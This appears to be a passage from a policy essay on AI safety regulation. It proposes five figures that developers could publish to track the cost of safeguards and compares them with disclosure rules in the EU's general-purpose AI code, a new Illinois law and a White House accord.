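The lack of a metric can be a reason to build one before doing much else. The US Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026*, a bill by Senators Todd Young and Maria Cantwell, would establish standards, metrics and evaluation tools for AI. With a good metric, a government could set a level of protection and let companies find the cheapest way to reach it, as sulphur limits did for power plants. Without one, companies may do no more than comply on paper.

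But governments have often set safety rules without a metric. After a boiler explosion killed 58 people at a Massachusetts shoe factory in 1905, the state wrote rules for building boilers, and engineers followed with a national code. The United States began licensing pilots and certifying aircraft under a 1926 law, decades before Barnett's figures begin. An article in Resources makes a similar case for AI using the work of Martin Weitzman, an economist who argued that climate risks are uncertain and possibly catastrophic enough to justify strong policies. The article adds that the worst AI risks could arrive within a few years, which leaves less time to prepare.

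The boiler comparison is weaker than it looks, because engineers could already calculate how much pressure a steel shell would bear, and nobody can calculate an equivalent limit for a language model. A rule that requires today's best safeguard could therefore become outdated.

Still, governments can reasonably require testing and reporting now and wait to pay per unit of safety until they have a reliable unit. Payments based on a bad unit waste money on every unit and reward people for gaming it. A required practice that turns out to be useless costs developers money until the government repeals it, but it can produce data in the meantime.

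### Five figures that would allow a partial curve

Developers could make a partial cost curve possible by publishing five figures for each model, with the date.

| Figure | What to publish | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Inference overhead | Extra computation as a share of the guarded model's own | It looks smaller beside a more expensive model |
| False refusal rate | Harmless requests blocked, with those sent to a weaker model counted separately | An average hides the rate for biologists or security staff |
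| Coverage | The dangers that the safeguards screen for, and the share of traffic screened | Total cost rises with coverage even if each safeguard gets cheaper |
| Red-teaming hours | All paid hours, the testers' pay and the serious vulnerabilities they found | Unskilled testers add hours cheaply |
| Review cost | Staff hours per million exchanges | It falls if customers take over the checking |

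Anyone with these figures could plot cost against time. To calculate a learning rate, they would also need to know how much the developer had used its safeguards. Companies treat traffic as a secret, but a learning rate depends only on ratios, which a developer could publish without revealing its actual traffic or costs. For example, it could announce that the total number of tokens it had screened had grown eightfold since its last release and that the cost per token had halved. Eightfold growth is three doublings, so the learning rate would be 1 − 0.5^(1/3), or about 21%.

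Disclosure could still expose some secrets, since a precise overhead can reveal details of a model's design. Rounding the figures or showing them only to an auditor would lower that risk. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) makes a related proposal that developers share who carries out evaluations and red-teaming, what resources those people have and how many weeks they get.

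### What the rules of 2026 require

The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) helps developers of the most advanced general-purpose models comply with the EU's AI Act. Signing is voluntary, but regulators will presume that companies following the code comply with the act, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Before releasing a model, developers send the EU's AI Office a report that must describe every safety measure, its limitations and how it holds up under attack. The report must also describe the resources given to the teams that test the model, which under the code should include adequate staff and computing budgets. The code suggests at least 20 business days for most tests. A developer could satisfy these documentation rules without stating an overhead or a false refusal rate.

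Illinois enacted its own law in July. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first in the United States to require independent third-party audits of large AI developers. The audits start in 2028, and penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation of the law and $3 million for later ones. An earlier version of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, lists what developers and auditors must publish, and the law firm's summary of the signed law matches that list.

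| Figure | EU code's documentation rules | Illinois law | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference overhead | No | No | No |
| False refusal rate | No | No | No |
| Coverage | A description | Partly, in summaries of risk assessments | No |
| Red-teaming hours | Partly, as resources for testers | Only the extent of outside testing | No |
| Review cost | No | No | No |

The Illinois audit checks whether a developer complies with the law, including the safety framework it wrote for itself. Auditors may see cost data, but their reports don't have to include any. Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and the state will publish combined figures from 2029. Most types of qualifying incident involve death, injury or a realised catastrophe, so the count could stay at zero for years. NASA's system collects the smaller mistakes that this definition leaves out.

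The White House accord, signed on 29 September, is a weaker source of data. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it names no common auditor or testing method, so two companies' audits may not be comparable.

The federal government also has a voluntary process for reviewing new models, which supports an executive order of 2 June. The process may collect some of the five figures, but the government has kept the framework confidential. In September a coalition urged President Trump to release it in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026).

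Developers could publish the figures without waiting for a new law. The Illinois bill encourages them to go beyond the required disclosures, and the companies that signed the accord have agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices.
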